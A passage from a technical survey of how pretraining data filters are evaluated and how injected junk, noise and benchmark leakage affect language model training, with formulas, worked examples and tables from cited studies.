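The pass rates also need to be compared with the rate for ordinary pages, which was 23%. A filter that kept 23% of pages at random would remove 77% of every kind of junk, so a high removal rate alone does not show that a filter recognizes junk. Boilerplate passed at about half the rate of ordinary pages, and tutorials at 2.6 times that rate.

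Planting doesn't show how common each type is in the pool. Somebody has to estimate that separately, for example by reading a few hundred ordinary pages. If type $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the pool and has retention rate $r_i$, its share after filtering is

$$\frac{s_i r_i}{\sum_j s_j r_j}.$$

Suppose the pool is 40% boilerplate, 24% school tutorials and 36% repair threads. The filter keeps $0.40 \times 0.12 = 0.048$ of the pool as boilerplate, 0.144 as tutorials and 0.036 as repair threads, 0.228 in total. The junk share falls from 40% to 21%, or to between 15% and 27% given the interval for boilerplate. The filter also discards 90% of the repair threads, which reduces their share of the text from 36% to 16%. A tester who measured only the junk share would miss this loss of practical advice.

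### Why catching easy junk says little

Random strings differ from good writing in nearly everything a filter could measure, so almost any filter removes them. If a filter keeps them, something is broken, but removing them is little evidence that it will also remove adverts and spam, which people write to look like useful pages. False articles are even harder to filter out, and in the example they pass nearly as often as the tutorials.

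Reflection's engineers measured this difference on real junk, pages where the software that reads scanned documents had got stuck and repeated the same text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, their detector for such pages caught 99.3% of severe cases but only 92.0% of all cases. The second figure includes the severe cases, so the rate for mild ones must have been lower than 92%. A test that used only severe cases would have overstated the share of bad pages the detector caught.

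A classifier's ranking of ordinary pages may also have little to do with this kind of damage. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on text scrambled to different degrees and found that training on cleaner text mostly improved predictions of messier text too. Filtering more strictly by classifier score showed no such pattern. A classifier could therefore rank scrambled pages last and still order the rest in a way that has no similar benefit.

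### Measuring wrongful removal

If a tester plants only junk, a filter that deletes everything gets a perfect score. So the tester also has to plant good text, including the kinds a filter is likely to misjudge.

Researchers have also tested a filter on text already in the pool, by sorting it by dialect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that C4's list of banned words removed 42% of documents in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a statistical model of word use in 60 million tweets, because the researchers had no practical or ethical way to identify the writers.

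*Data Caricatures* (2025) extends this to 16 learned filters for language, toxicity and quality. The researchers compared the filters' average scores on web texts that the same kind of dialect model labelled African-American or White-aligned with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the African-American texts. Those texts were also about a third shorter on average, and since some classifiers are sensitive to length, dialect may not explain the whole difference.

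The paper also shows that documents of "known" type can be mislabelled. Human annotators found no features of African-American English in 55.3% of the texts to which the dialect model had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of these were lists of search terms and musicians' names. A stricter cut-off should reduce this problem, but if the labels are wrong, a planting test measures how much of some other kind of text the filter keeps. *AboutMe* (2024) avoids the need for a dialect model by testing ten quality and English-language filters on web pages where people describe themselves.

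Filters can also treat documents under the same broad label very differently. A second experiment in *Data Caricatures* used interview transcripts, hip-hop lyrics and tweets, all in African-American English. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts over both other sources, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. A tester who planted only transcripts would get a reassuring result, but such transcripts are rare on the web.

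### Exam questions in a haystack

A planting test can also show which documents a filter favours too much. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English language models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted benchmark questions instead of junk. They were trying to explain why more benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, than into that of the first OLMo. They estimated that 24% of MMLU's questions appeared word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo, though some matches were false alarms, such as "Which of the following statements is true?". The filters had changed between the two models, and the newer data included text selected by the DCLM classifier.

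The team took 15 questions from MMLU (three from each of five subjects), ten school maths problems from GSM8K and ten very hard science questions from GPQA. They turned each one into a document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution. They mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 from FineWeb and scored all 100,000 with four classifiers: DCLM's, FineWeb-Edu's, the one used for the first OLMo, and their own.

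The DCLM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K document in the top 5% of the collection. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently. Both results fit the classifiers' training, since a solved exam question looks much like the DCLM classifier's question-and-answer examples and the school material that scores highly under FineWeb-Edu's prompt. The team's own classifier, which was trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not raise the questions' ranking much.

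Suppose a leaked question makes up one document in a million before filtering. If a filter keeps the top 5% of documents and the leaked one is among them, it becomes one in 50,000, so any given batch of training text is 20 times as likely to contain it. DCLM-Baseline keeps about a tenth of documents, so the increase there would be about tenfold.

This makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. If a model trained on DCLM-filtered text does better on MMLU, it may have learned more from clear explanations, or it may have seen more of the test. Godey and colleagues tried to measure the effect of seeing the test by comparing accuracy on the MMLU questions they had found in OLMo 2's training data with accuracy on the rest. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model did 6.2 percentage points better on the questions in its data. But EuroLLM, a model from another group, had a gap of 6.4 points on the same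 questions. The questions may be easier, or they may be common enough on the web that EuroLLM saw them too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of OLMo 2's score comes from leaked questions.

The haystack test is small. Even with 25 successes out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%, and five subjects can't represent all of MMLU. The planted documents were also tidier than a real leak, which would probably include a site's menus and adverts and might score lower. Still, it is hard to doubt that the DCLM classifier favours exam questions, because this follows from its training examples. The team's own models, trained on data filtered with the classifier that didn't favour exam questions, had disappointing benchmark scores. This is consistent with exam-like text accounting for part of the other filters' advantage, although the models differed from their competitors in many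 other ways.

### Noise in graded amounts

Planted documents can be damaged to different degrees. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DataRater*, a paper from Google DeepMind, to test a filter that learns from its effect on training. They took text from one distribution and replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, from 0 (clean) to 1 (completely random). A good filter should separate clean text from noise and also rank lightly damaged text above heavily damaged text.

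The filter, also called DataRater, is a small neural network that gives each text $x$ a score $\phi(x)$. It needs no reference set and no ratings. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The network scores a batch of texts, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: $w(x_i) = e^{\phi(x_i)} / \sum_j e^{\phi(x_j)}$.
2. A language model takes a training step in which each text counts in proportion to its weight. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for its loss, the step follows the gradient $\sum_i w(x_i)\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i; \theta)$.
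3. After two such steps, the program measures the language model's loss on held-out text.
4. The program works backwards through the training steps to find how a small change to the scores would have altered that loss, and adjusts the scoring network to lower it.

A text gets a high score if training on it makes the model better at predicting other text. In the noise test, the learned weights followed the noise level increasingly closely, with cleaner sequences getting more weight. A text with a few wrong tokens should still get some weight, because a model can learn from it. In a simplified case, the paper derives a weight inversely proportional to the typical size of the error the noise adds to the gradient.

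This is a more demanding test than counting the documents that pass the filter, but random tokens are still easy to detect. The scoring network had also trained on data with the same kind of noise, so the result doesn't show how it would score kinds of junk absent from its training data.

Calian and colleagues then applied the method to three real datasets, training a separate scoring network for each using eight language models of 400 million parameters. They chose how much to discard by trying five settings on a very small model. Discarding 10% worked best for C4, 50% for a version of C4 without its cleaning rules, and 75% for the Pile, a large collection from varied sources. These settings were also best for larger models, up to a billion parameters.

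On the two less filtered datasets, the billion-parameter models matched the unfiltered baseline with much less compute, saving up to 46.6% after counting the compute used to score the text. On the Pile, HellaSwag accuracy rose from 41.5% to 46.2%. On C4, which had already been cleaned with strict rules, the gains were small and loss on Wikipedia got slightly worse. Across all datasets, model sizes and measures, filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons.

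The savings don't count the compute used to train the scoring network, which was about 58.4% of the compute for one training run of a billion-parameter model. Even at the best saving, a developer who trained only one such model would use more compute overall than without the method, and a net saving would appear only during the second run. The method makes more sense for a dataset that many models will use, or for a much larger model if the savings carry over to that size, which the paper didn't test.

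The lowest-rated texts in the Pile included encoding errors, badly scanned pages and long tables of numbers, but also text in languages other than English. The held-out text also came from the Pile, which is over 97% English, so text in other languages did little to lower the loss on it. Removing that text would be a mistake for a multilingual model, and the noise test couldn't have revealed this because the planted documents included no good text of an unusual kind.

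### The same facts in a different style

Tutorials and forum threads differ in topic, length and layout as well as style. If the classifier scores planted tutorials higher than planted threads, any of these differences could be the reason. In a paired test, the tester plants two versions of each document that differ in only one respect.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, ran such a test on 100,000 pages from FineWeb. They instructed a large language model to rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, keeping every fact, name and date, adding nothing, and staying within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5, two of them from NemoCurator, Nvidia's set of data-curation tools.

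| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose past the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 7% for FineWeb-Edu.) Even a rise of 0.3 points can matter, because few pages score 3 or more without it. FineWeb-Edu contains about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so letting in another 6% of pages would change the corpus considerably.

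In one of the paper's examples, a customer's cheerful review of a chocolate tea scored 0.52. The rewritten version refers to the customer as "a user" and puts the review under a heading about the preparation of a notable cup of tea. It is no more informative than the original, but it scored 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu's pipeline would round up to 3, so it would keep the review. Rewriting a page about a classroom activity on binary code barely changed its score, from 4.17 to 4.15.

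The paper presents this as a weakness that people could exploit to get bad text into training data. The result also measures style bias, and is perhaps more useful for that, since the filter puts ordinary writers of reviews and forum posts at a disadvantage even when nobody is attacking it. In a further test with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in every area.

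Part of the increase is justified, because FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt takes marks off for disorganised writing, and a rewrite that puts a muddled page in order deserves a somewhat higher score under that prompt. The rewriting model also did not always follow its instructions. In the binary-code example, it added a closing sentence recommending the activity to teachers. The experiment would be stronger with a third version of each page, tidied up but still in the writer's own voice.

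Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three people rate each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those from a Llama model. This suggests that the classifier's scores are too high partly because it imitates a large model's ratings, which are also too high. But the researchers had selected pages whose scores changed most after the text was rewritten, so the gap on typical pages could be much smaller.

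### Labelled test sets

Instead of planting documents, a tester can take pages from the web and have people or a language model label them as good or bad. The junk is then real, but the labels are opinions, and a random sample may contain very few examples of a rare type.

Small labelled sets also give imprecise estimates of accuracy. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), about an Arabic language model, compares three quality classifiers on 52 labelled documents. With that few documents, a measured accuracy of 80% would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

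For rare types, Reflection's engineers used a compromise between planting and random sampling. To test their detector for repetitive pages, they sampled more heavily from groups with a high risk of repetition, then weighted each page to correct for this. A page from a group sampled ten times as heavily counted for a tenth as much. This gave them enough real failures to measure, and overall figures that still applied to the whole corpus. The detector wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages.

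The same engineers compared quality classifiers for web pages in three tests on labelled sets. Two tests use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good page scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The third uses a rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | In-house fastText | In-house classifier |
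|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Difficult hand-picked pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

These figures overstate how good the in-house classifiers are. The company trained both on several hundred thousand pages labelled by its own judge, a language model with a handwritten prompt. The same judge labelled the ordinary web pages in the first test, so the AUC of 0.949 there mostly shows that the classifier reproduces the judge's labels well. Another of the company's judges produced the ranking in the third test.

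The hand-picked pages are better evidence. The engineers chose them to expose particular weaknesses, for instance with well-written pages on taboo subjects, and gave them labels they considered beyond dispute. But the set was small, and the same engineers also decided what the judge should look for. FineWeb-Edu's score of 0.517 therefore means that it performed close to chance on pages chosen to be difficult, under a standard of quality it was never designed to apply.

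The simple classifiers in the two fastText columns differ mainly in their training examples. Changing the examples raised the AUC on ordinary pages from 0.595 to 0.850, and replacing fastText with the in-house model raised it further to 0.949. By this measure, changing the examples helped more than changing the model.

Besides measuring agreement with a judge, the engineers used each classifier to sort the same English web text into quality tiers, trained models of several sizes with the same repeat rates for each tier, and compared the losses. On average, models trained using DCLM's classifier would have needed 1.35 times as much compute to match the losses reached with the in-house classifier. The company treats differences below 5% as noise, so this is a clear gain. It is also much stronger evidence than the AUCs, because it measures trained models. However, the company chose the validation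 text, and a different selection might favour a different classifier.

In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, all three tests ranked the in-house classifier first, which was probably what the company most needed to know. But the tests ranked the two public classifiers differently. DCLM's did better on the hand-picked pages, and FineWeb-Edu's did better on the other two tests. The report therefore can't be entirely right when it concludes that the tests put the classifiers in the same order as the training runs did.

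### From retention rates to a better model

Few developers can afford a set of training runs for every filter. An appendix by Mohri and colleagues gives a formula that connects retention rates directly to a model's predictions, for a simple case. Suppose a question has one right answer. Among the training passages relevant to it, a share $p$ gives the right answer and the rest give wrong ones. Suppose also that a large, well-trained model gives the right answer the probability $p$, in effect letting the passages vote. A filter keeps a share $c$ of the right passages and a share $w$ of the wrong ones, so the probability becomes

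$$p' = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)w}.$$

The gain is the amount by which the loss on the right answer falls:

$$\log\frac{p'}{p} = -\log\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{w}{c}\right).$$

The gain is positive when $w$ is smaller than $c$, meaning the filter removes a larger share of the wrong passages than of the right ones. The total amount of text removed doesn't by itself determine whether there is a gain.

The retention rates from the worked example give one case of each kind. Let $p$ be 0.8 in both.

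- For a question about treating a cold, suppose the right answers are in school tutorials (60% kept) and the wrong ones in adverts for miracle cures (8% kept). Then $w/c$ is 0.13 and the gain is $-\log(0.827) = 0.19$. The probability of the right answer rises from 80% to 97%.
- For a question about a leaking tap, suppose the right answers are in repair threads (10% kept) and the wrong ones in fluent but false articles (55% kept). Then $w/c$ is 5.5 and the gain is $-\log(1.9) = -0.64$. The probability of the right answer falls from 80% to 42%.

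The same filter at the same threshold thus helps with the first question and does serious harm with the second. An average retention rate for good text would hide this difference.

The gain is at most $-\log p$, which a filter would reach by removing every wrong passage and keeping some right ones. In the Common Crawl search by Mohri and colleagues, questions on medical genetics averaged 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 refuting ones. If those were the only pages that counted, $p$ would be 0.92 and a perfect filter could lower the loss by only 0.08. A bad filter can do unlimited harm, because $w/c$ can be arbitrarily large. Filters that keep only 1% or 2% of the pool are a particular risk, because they may remove nearly all the right passages on an obscure subject.

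The formula makes strong assumptions. Real models don't simply count votes, and many questions have more than one acceptable answer. The rates $c$ and $w$ should also describe passages weighted by their similarity to the question, but a planting test measures them for a whole type of document. The formula also leaves out compute, which is one of the main reasons for filtering.

In this model of learning, a passage affects an answer only to the extent that it resembles the question. A false article about plumbing strongly affects the answer to a question about a leaking tap, while a page of random strings has almost no effect. If real models behave in the same way, the junk that filters catch most easily also does the least damage to what a large model knows.

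## What injected junk does to a trained model

To test whether random strings affect real models as little as that formula implies, researchers train one model on clean text and another on the same text with a known amount of junk. They then compare the two on clean text that neither has seen. The results range from no measurable harm to a twentyfold drop in the number of facts a model stores. The kind of junk explains much of that range, but the design of the experiment also matters.

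### Adding junk or replacing clean text

Suppose a developer can afford to train on 100 billion tokens, and 20% of the corpus is junk. The model reads 20 billion tokens of junk, but it also reads 20 billion fewer tokens of clean text. If its loss is higher than that of a model trained on clean text alone, either change could be the reason. It takes more runs to separate them:

| Run | Clean tokens | Junk tokens | Compute |
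|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 100 billion | 0 | 1 |
| Junk replaces clean text | 80 billion | 20 billion | 1 |
| Clean text only, stopped early | 80 billion | 0 | 0.8 |
| Junk added to clean text | 100 billion | 25 billion | 1.25 |

The run that replaces some clean text with junk uses the same amount of clean text as the run that stops early, so any difference between them comes from the junk. Adding junk without removing any clean text shows whether the junk does harm when the developer has the compute for the extra steps.

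The number of passes over the data also matters. A model that misses a fifth of 100 billion clean tokens misses new information if the tokens are all different, but if they come from 25 passes over a corpus of 4 billion tokens, it still sees every page 20 times. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) describes one-pass experiments on samples of C4 between 100 million and 10 billion tokens, with noise in a chosen share of the documents, so 25% noise means a quarter less intact text.

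*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports experiments on models with 124 million parameters. Adding corrupted text to the clean training text raised loss on clean test text only slightly. The increase was still modest when corrupted text replaced some of the clean text and the number of training steps stayed fixed.

### Random tokens in a small GPT-2

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI's 2019 release. Their clean text was OpenWebText, 8 billion tokens of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. They made junk by drawing tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. They drew about 100 of these tokens more often than the rest because some symbols recur in real garbled pages. The junk made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data.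 Each model trained on about 197 billion tokens, in 300,000 steps of 655,360 tokens.

On clean held-out text, the loss was about 0.2% higher with 5% junk and about 1% higher with 20%, or roughly 0.006 and 0.03 for a loss near 3. Because the number of steps was fixed, the model with 20% junk also trained on 39 billion fewer clean tokens. The missing tokens were all repeats, since the model still went through OpenWebText nearly 20 times instead of nearly 25. When Ru and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of clean training, the gap shrank, so part of the increase came from training on less clean text. After 100,000 steps, a larger model with 774 million parameters had a loss of 2.83 with 5% junk and 2.82 without junk.

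On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with junk had a lower loss than the one trained without it. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise might make a model more robust, as some work on images has found. But they trained only one model at each noise level, so the difference could also be chance variation between runs.

They then froze each model and trained small classifiers on its internal features for four text classification tests. The classifiers were either linear or small neural networks. The average accuracies were:

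| Junk in training | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5%, from a narrow band of tokens | 69.78% | 71.08% |

The reported spread on individual tests is up to 1.28 points either way, so the first four rows show no effect of junk. The paper still warns that random noise may harm downstream performance. Its evidence is the last row, where the junk tokens came from a bell curve over a narrow part of the vocabulary. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the linear classifier but not with the neural network. This is weak evidence of harm, because the drop depends on the classifier and comes from a single pretrained model.

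### Why recognisable junk costs little

Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that no stretch of text could be the beginning of both a clean document and a junk one. A model that has just read part of a clean page then has no reason to expect junk next, and the best prediction is the same as it would be without junk in the corpus. In other words, the junk causes only a covariate shift. If junk makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the loss on the mixture splits into two parts:

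$$L_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{junk}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{clean}}.$$

A model with enough capacity can minimise each part separately.

A short calculation gives a limit on the cost even when junk and text can begin in the same way. Suppose a model has learned the mixture perfectly. It gives a clean document $x$ a probability of at least $(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x)$, so its total loss on that document rises by at most

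$$\log \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 20% junk, that is 0.22 for the whole document, or about 0.0002 per token if the document has 1,000 tokens. Ru and colleagues measured an increase more than a hundred times larger, so confusion between junk and text can explain almost none of it. The rest has to come from imperfect training, including the missing clean text and the steps and parameters used to learn the junk.

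For a model that can't fit both kinds of text perfectly, Ru and colleagues work out when fitting the junk is worthwhile. Let $p_c$ and $p_n$ be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean text gives to a clean token and to a junk token. (Each is $e^{-L}$ for the relevant loss.) Suppose that raising $p_n$ by a small amount $\varepsilon/k$ lowers $p_c$ by $\varepsilon$. Then fitting the junk lowers the loss on the mixture only if

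$$\alpha\, p_c > (1-\alpha)\, k\, p_n.$$

If $k$ is large, each small improvement on the junk raises the loss on clean text a lot, so the best model for the mixture mostly doesn't fit the junk. Estimates of $k$ from the trained models were well above 1. The formula also implies that junk does less harm when it is easier to predict, because $p_n$ is then higher. Consistent with this, models trained with junk from the narrow band of tokens had a lower loss on clean text than models trained with the same amount of evenly spread junk.

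### Scrambled pages and invented words

Mohri and colleagues used much more junk and let compute vary. They kept a 670-million-token sample of unfiltered Common Crawl intact and added either random strings of invented words or pages with their words shuffled. The shuffled pages came to as much as eight times the original sample, at which point about a tenth of the documents were unshuffled. For each mixture, they tried models of several sizes, starting at 15 million parameters, and tuned the number of training steps and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits overfitting. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic corpus Cosmopedia.

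Any amount of added junk made the smallest model worse. At 330 million parameters, every scrambled mixture except the largest reached a lower loss than the untouched pool after about 11 billion training tokens. The largest had not done so by 100 billion tokens, though its loss was still falling. With random strings, the losses stayed closer to the pool's, and the gap narrowed as models grew. A small amount of random strings, 20% of the pool, helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues attribute this either to reduced overfitting or to an accidental resemblance to real text, which also consists of short words separated by spaces.

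The scrambled pages were additional pages from Common Crawl, not copies of pages in the pool, and scrambling leaves some of their information intact. A shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that the two words are related. The result therefore doesn't show that scrambled text is good training material.

The model trained on the pool alone also repeats its data many times, going through the pool about 16 times in 11 billion training tokens. Adding scrambled pages worth twice the pool cuts this to between five and six readings of each page, old or new. The scrambled pages, which provide rough word statistics from unfamiliar text, therefore replace about ten further readings of the pool. The result may reflect the low value of those later repeats as much as the value of scrambled text. Scrambling the pool's own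 pages would separate the two explanations, because it would add noise without adding information.

Mohri and colleagues compared the 330-million-parameter model trained on the pool with one trained on the pool plus twice as much scrambled text. The model trained with scrambled text had lower loss averaged over whole documents, but not on the first token. At that point the model has no earlier text from which to recognise a scrambled page, and two-thirds of its training documents began with a random word.

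By the limit above, this uncertainty can add at most $\log 3$, or 1.1, to the total loss on a document. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.001 per token, which would be hard to notice in an average. Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to avoid the problem, but they consider it unimportant because most uses involve more than a few tokens. That seems right for a model that gets a prompt. But without a prompt, a model that had learned this mixture perfectly would produce scrambled text two times out of three.

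### Why the size of the model matters

To explain why small models suffer and larger ones don't, Mohri and colleagues analyse a much simpler learner, a linear model with limited rank. It predicts an output vector $Y$ from an input vector $X$ by multiplying by a matrix $UV^\top$ of rank $r$. The rank is the number of independent input-output patterns that the matrix can hold, and it plays the part of model size. The data come from several tasks, each with one pattern to learn, and inputs from different tasks lie in directions at right angles to one another. The lowest possible error is then

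$$\min_{U,V}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y - UV^\top X\rVert^2 = \sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \xi \rVert^2,$$

where $\xi$ is noise that no model could predict and the $\sigma_j$ are singular values, which measure how much each pattern contributes to the data, in decreasing order. The model fits the $r$ largest patterns and misses the rest.

Suppose 60% of the data is ordinary prose and 40% is recipes, and their patterns are equally strong and have unrelated outputs. A rank-2 model fits both. If we add scrambled pages until they make up half the data, prose falls to 30% and recipes to 20%. Each task's $\sigma_j^2$ is proportional to its share of the data, so the best rank-2 model now fits the scrambled pages and the prose but does not fit recipes. A rank-3 model fits all three tasks, and predicts prose and recipes as well as if there were no junk.

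This matches the pattern in the experiments and suggests that a small model first loses whatever is rare in the mixture. It also implies that purely random junk takes up no capacity, since it has no pattern to fit. But the analysis assumes that inputs from different tasks never overlap, which amounts to assuming that junk is perfectly recognisable, and this assumption most needs testing. With enough rank, a standard training method will eventually find the best solution, but the formula doesn't include the number of training steps, so it can't predict how long junk delays that.

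### Junk that looks like useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a kind of junk that is much harder to recognise. They generated short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. Knowing which of 300 universities somebody attended, for example, counts as $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits. Without junk, models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

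The junk also consisted of biographies, of people drawn from a set of 100 million. Training was too short for most of these people to appear even once, so what a model learned about one of them was unlikely to be useful again. Junk made up seven eighths of the training tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models eight times as long, so that each useful fact appeared as many times as it would have without the junk.

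Even so, the stored knowledge fell by as much as a factor of 20. The table gives these factors, all relative to a model trained on each fact 100 times without junk. In some runs, each useful biography began with a special marker token.

| Times each useful fact appeared | Without a marker | With a marker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 (no loss) |
| 600 | 1.5 | not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | not reported |

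Longer training recovers most of the loss, but the run with 1,000 appearances and junk takes 80 times as long as the baseline and still stores less. The table's comparison with the baseline also understates the harm from junk, because a model trained on each fact 1,000 times without junk would store about twice as much as the baseline. Compared with that model, junk cut the stored knowledge by a factor of about 2.6.

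The same amount of junk did no harm when it consisted of repeated biographies of only 1,000 people. A model soon learns those and then has nothing more to learn from them. So the harmful junk in this study is text that keeps giving the model new but useless details to memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial number of a random product as an example from the web. Random tokens differ from this kind of junk because their next token is unpredictable from the start, and they don't resemble the text a model needs to learn.

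The marker's effect fits the account of recognisable junk. Nobody told the model what the token meant, but the token was a reliable sign that the facts after it would come up again. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every web page. Their experiment only partly supports this, because all the useful text had one marker and none of the junk did. There are millions of real domains, and many contain both useful text and junk.

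Mohri and colleagues think the study agrees with their finding that a model has to be large enough. But size can't be the whole explanation, because models of the same size recovered when they were trained longer. This kind of junk also slows learning.

Fluent false text is harder to deal with than useless biographies, because longer training and larger models don't remove the problem. Suppose 20% of the pages naming the capital of France say Copenhagen but otherwise look like the rest. A model that learns this corpus perfectly will give "Paris" a probability of 80%. Its loss on a page with the right answer is higher by $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$, the same limit as for 20% random junk. With random junk, most of the increase comes in the first few words of a page, but with false text all of it falls on the word "Paris".

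The average loss over a page of 1,000 tokens would again rise by about 0.0002, which is too small to notice. Experiments that report only average loss can therefore miss the damage that false text does. None of the injection experiments here planted fluent falsehoods, so the harm that Mohri and colleagues expect from such text remains a prediction.

### Noise inside documents can make training fail

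Junk can also damage the training process itself. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) put random tokens inside otherwise clean documents. They object that Ru and colleagues, who reported no training failures, tested too narrow a kind of noise. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each configuration. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous best for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged.

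With noise, many did. In models with 540 million parameters, none of the 20 runs diverged at 30% noise and all 20 did at 70%. Three features of the noise or the model made failure more likely:

- The noise used a small set of tokens. Five different tokens caused more failures than the full vocabulary of 200,000, and it made little difference whether the five were common or rare.
- The noise came between the clean tokens instead of overwriting them.
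- The model had many layers. One with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise, whereas making models wider had little effect.

The earlier argument covers the loss of a model that training has successfully fitted, not whether training succeeds. This may be why noise made of five tokens did more harm than the argument implies, even though it is very easy to recognise. Noise in the middle of a document also changes what follows a clean prefix, so the next token after "the capital of" may be random.

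The failures came with very large attention scores. When a transformer processes a token, it computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that determine how much each one contributes. Very large scores put nearly all the weight on one token, which destabilises training. In the noisy runs, failures occurred only in configurations where the largest score exceeded about 1,800. The threshold was about 4,000 for failures caused by an excessive learning rate, so engineers can use the scores to tell the two problems apart.

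Normalising the vectors that produce the attention scores, a technique called QK-layernorm, prevented every failure, even at 70% noise. The original models did not use it, so the experiment shows a danger for some designs but not all. Cleaning the data still gave the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Mohri and colleagues had named this design as a possible exception to their results, but the mixture-of-experts models failed about as often as ordinary ones.

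### Preparing a model for noise

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the model's starting point instead of the data. Before ordinary pretraining, they trained it briefly on sequences generated by 1,000 untrained recurrent neural networks, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running state forward. The sequences look like gibberish, but each token depends on the ones before it. The idea is that once a model has learned to detect such dependencies, text without them will affect it less.

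In the main experiment, a model with 160 million parameters trained on C4 for 10,000 steps, and random tokens replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the training sequences. The preparation took 500 steps. In one set of runs, averaged over three seeds, it lowered the final loss on clean text by these amounts:

| Share of noise | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.052 |

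The gain grows with the noise, but it is already half its largest size with no noise, so the method is partly a better way to start training in general. Results from a model with a billion parameters also suggest this. Guo and colleagues measured its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Preparation lowered perplexity from 114 to 77 with clean data and from 160 to 94 with 15% noise. These are reductions in loss of 0.40 and 0.53, so about three quarters of the benefit at 15% noise doesn't depend on the noise.

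After 65 million tokens of preparation, the billion-parameter model still needed up to 49% fewer tokens of natural text to match the final loss of an unprepared one. Both models trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, and the head start may matter much less in a run a thousand times as long. The short runs probably also help explain why noise did so much harm here. Without preparation, 15% noise raised perplexity on LAMBADA from 114 to 160, far more than the small effects that Ru and colleagues found after 20 passes over their text would suggest.

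Controls show that the order of the synthetic tokens matters. Sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples gave almost no benefit. Guo and colleagues also measured how much weight the models gave to earlier noise when predicting further noise. In unprepared models, this weight rose during training. In prepared models, it started higher but fell below the level in unprepared models within 2,000 steps, mainly in the later layers. Guo and colleagues think this drop is how the method protects the model, but it could be a by-product, especially since a model needs to use some of the earlier noise to detect that it is in a noisy passage.

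### Does cleaner training text help even on dirty text?

Most of these experiments judge models on clean text, which favours clean training data from the outset. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a more demanding test called data-conditioning. Train one model on a clean dataset and another on a dirty one, for the same number of steps, and test both on the *dirty* data. The clean dataset is better conditioned if

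$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \le L(\theta_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}}),$$

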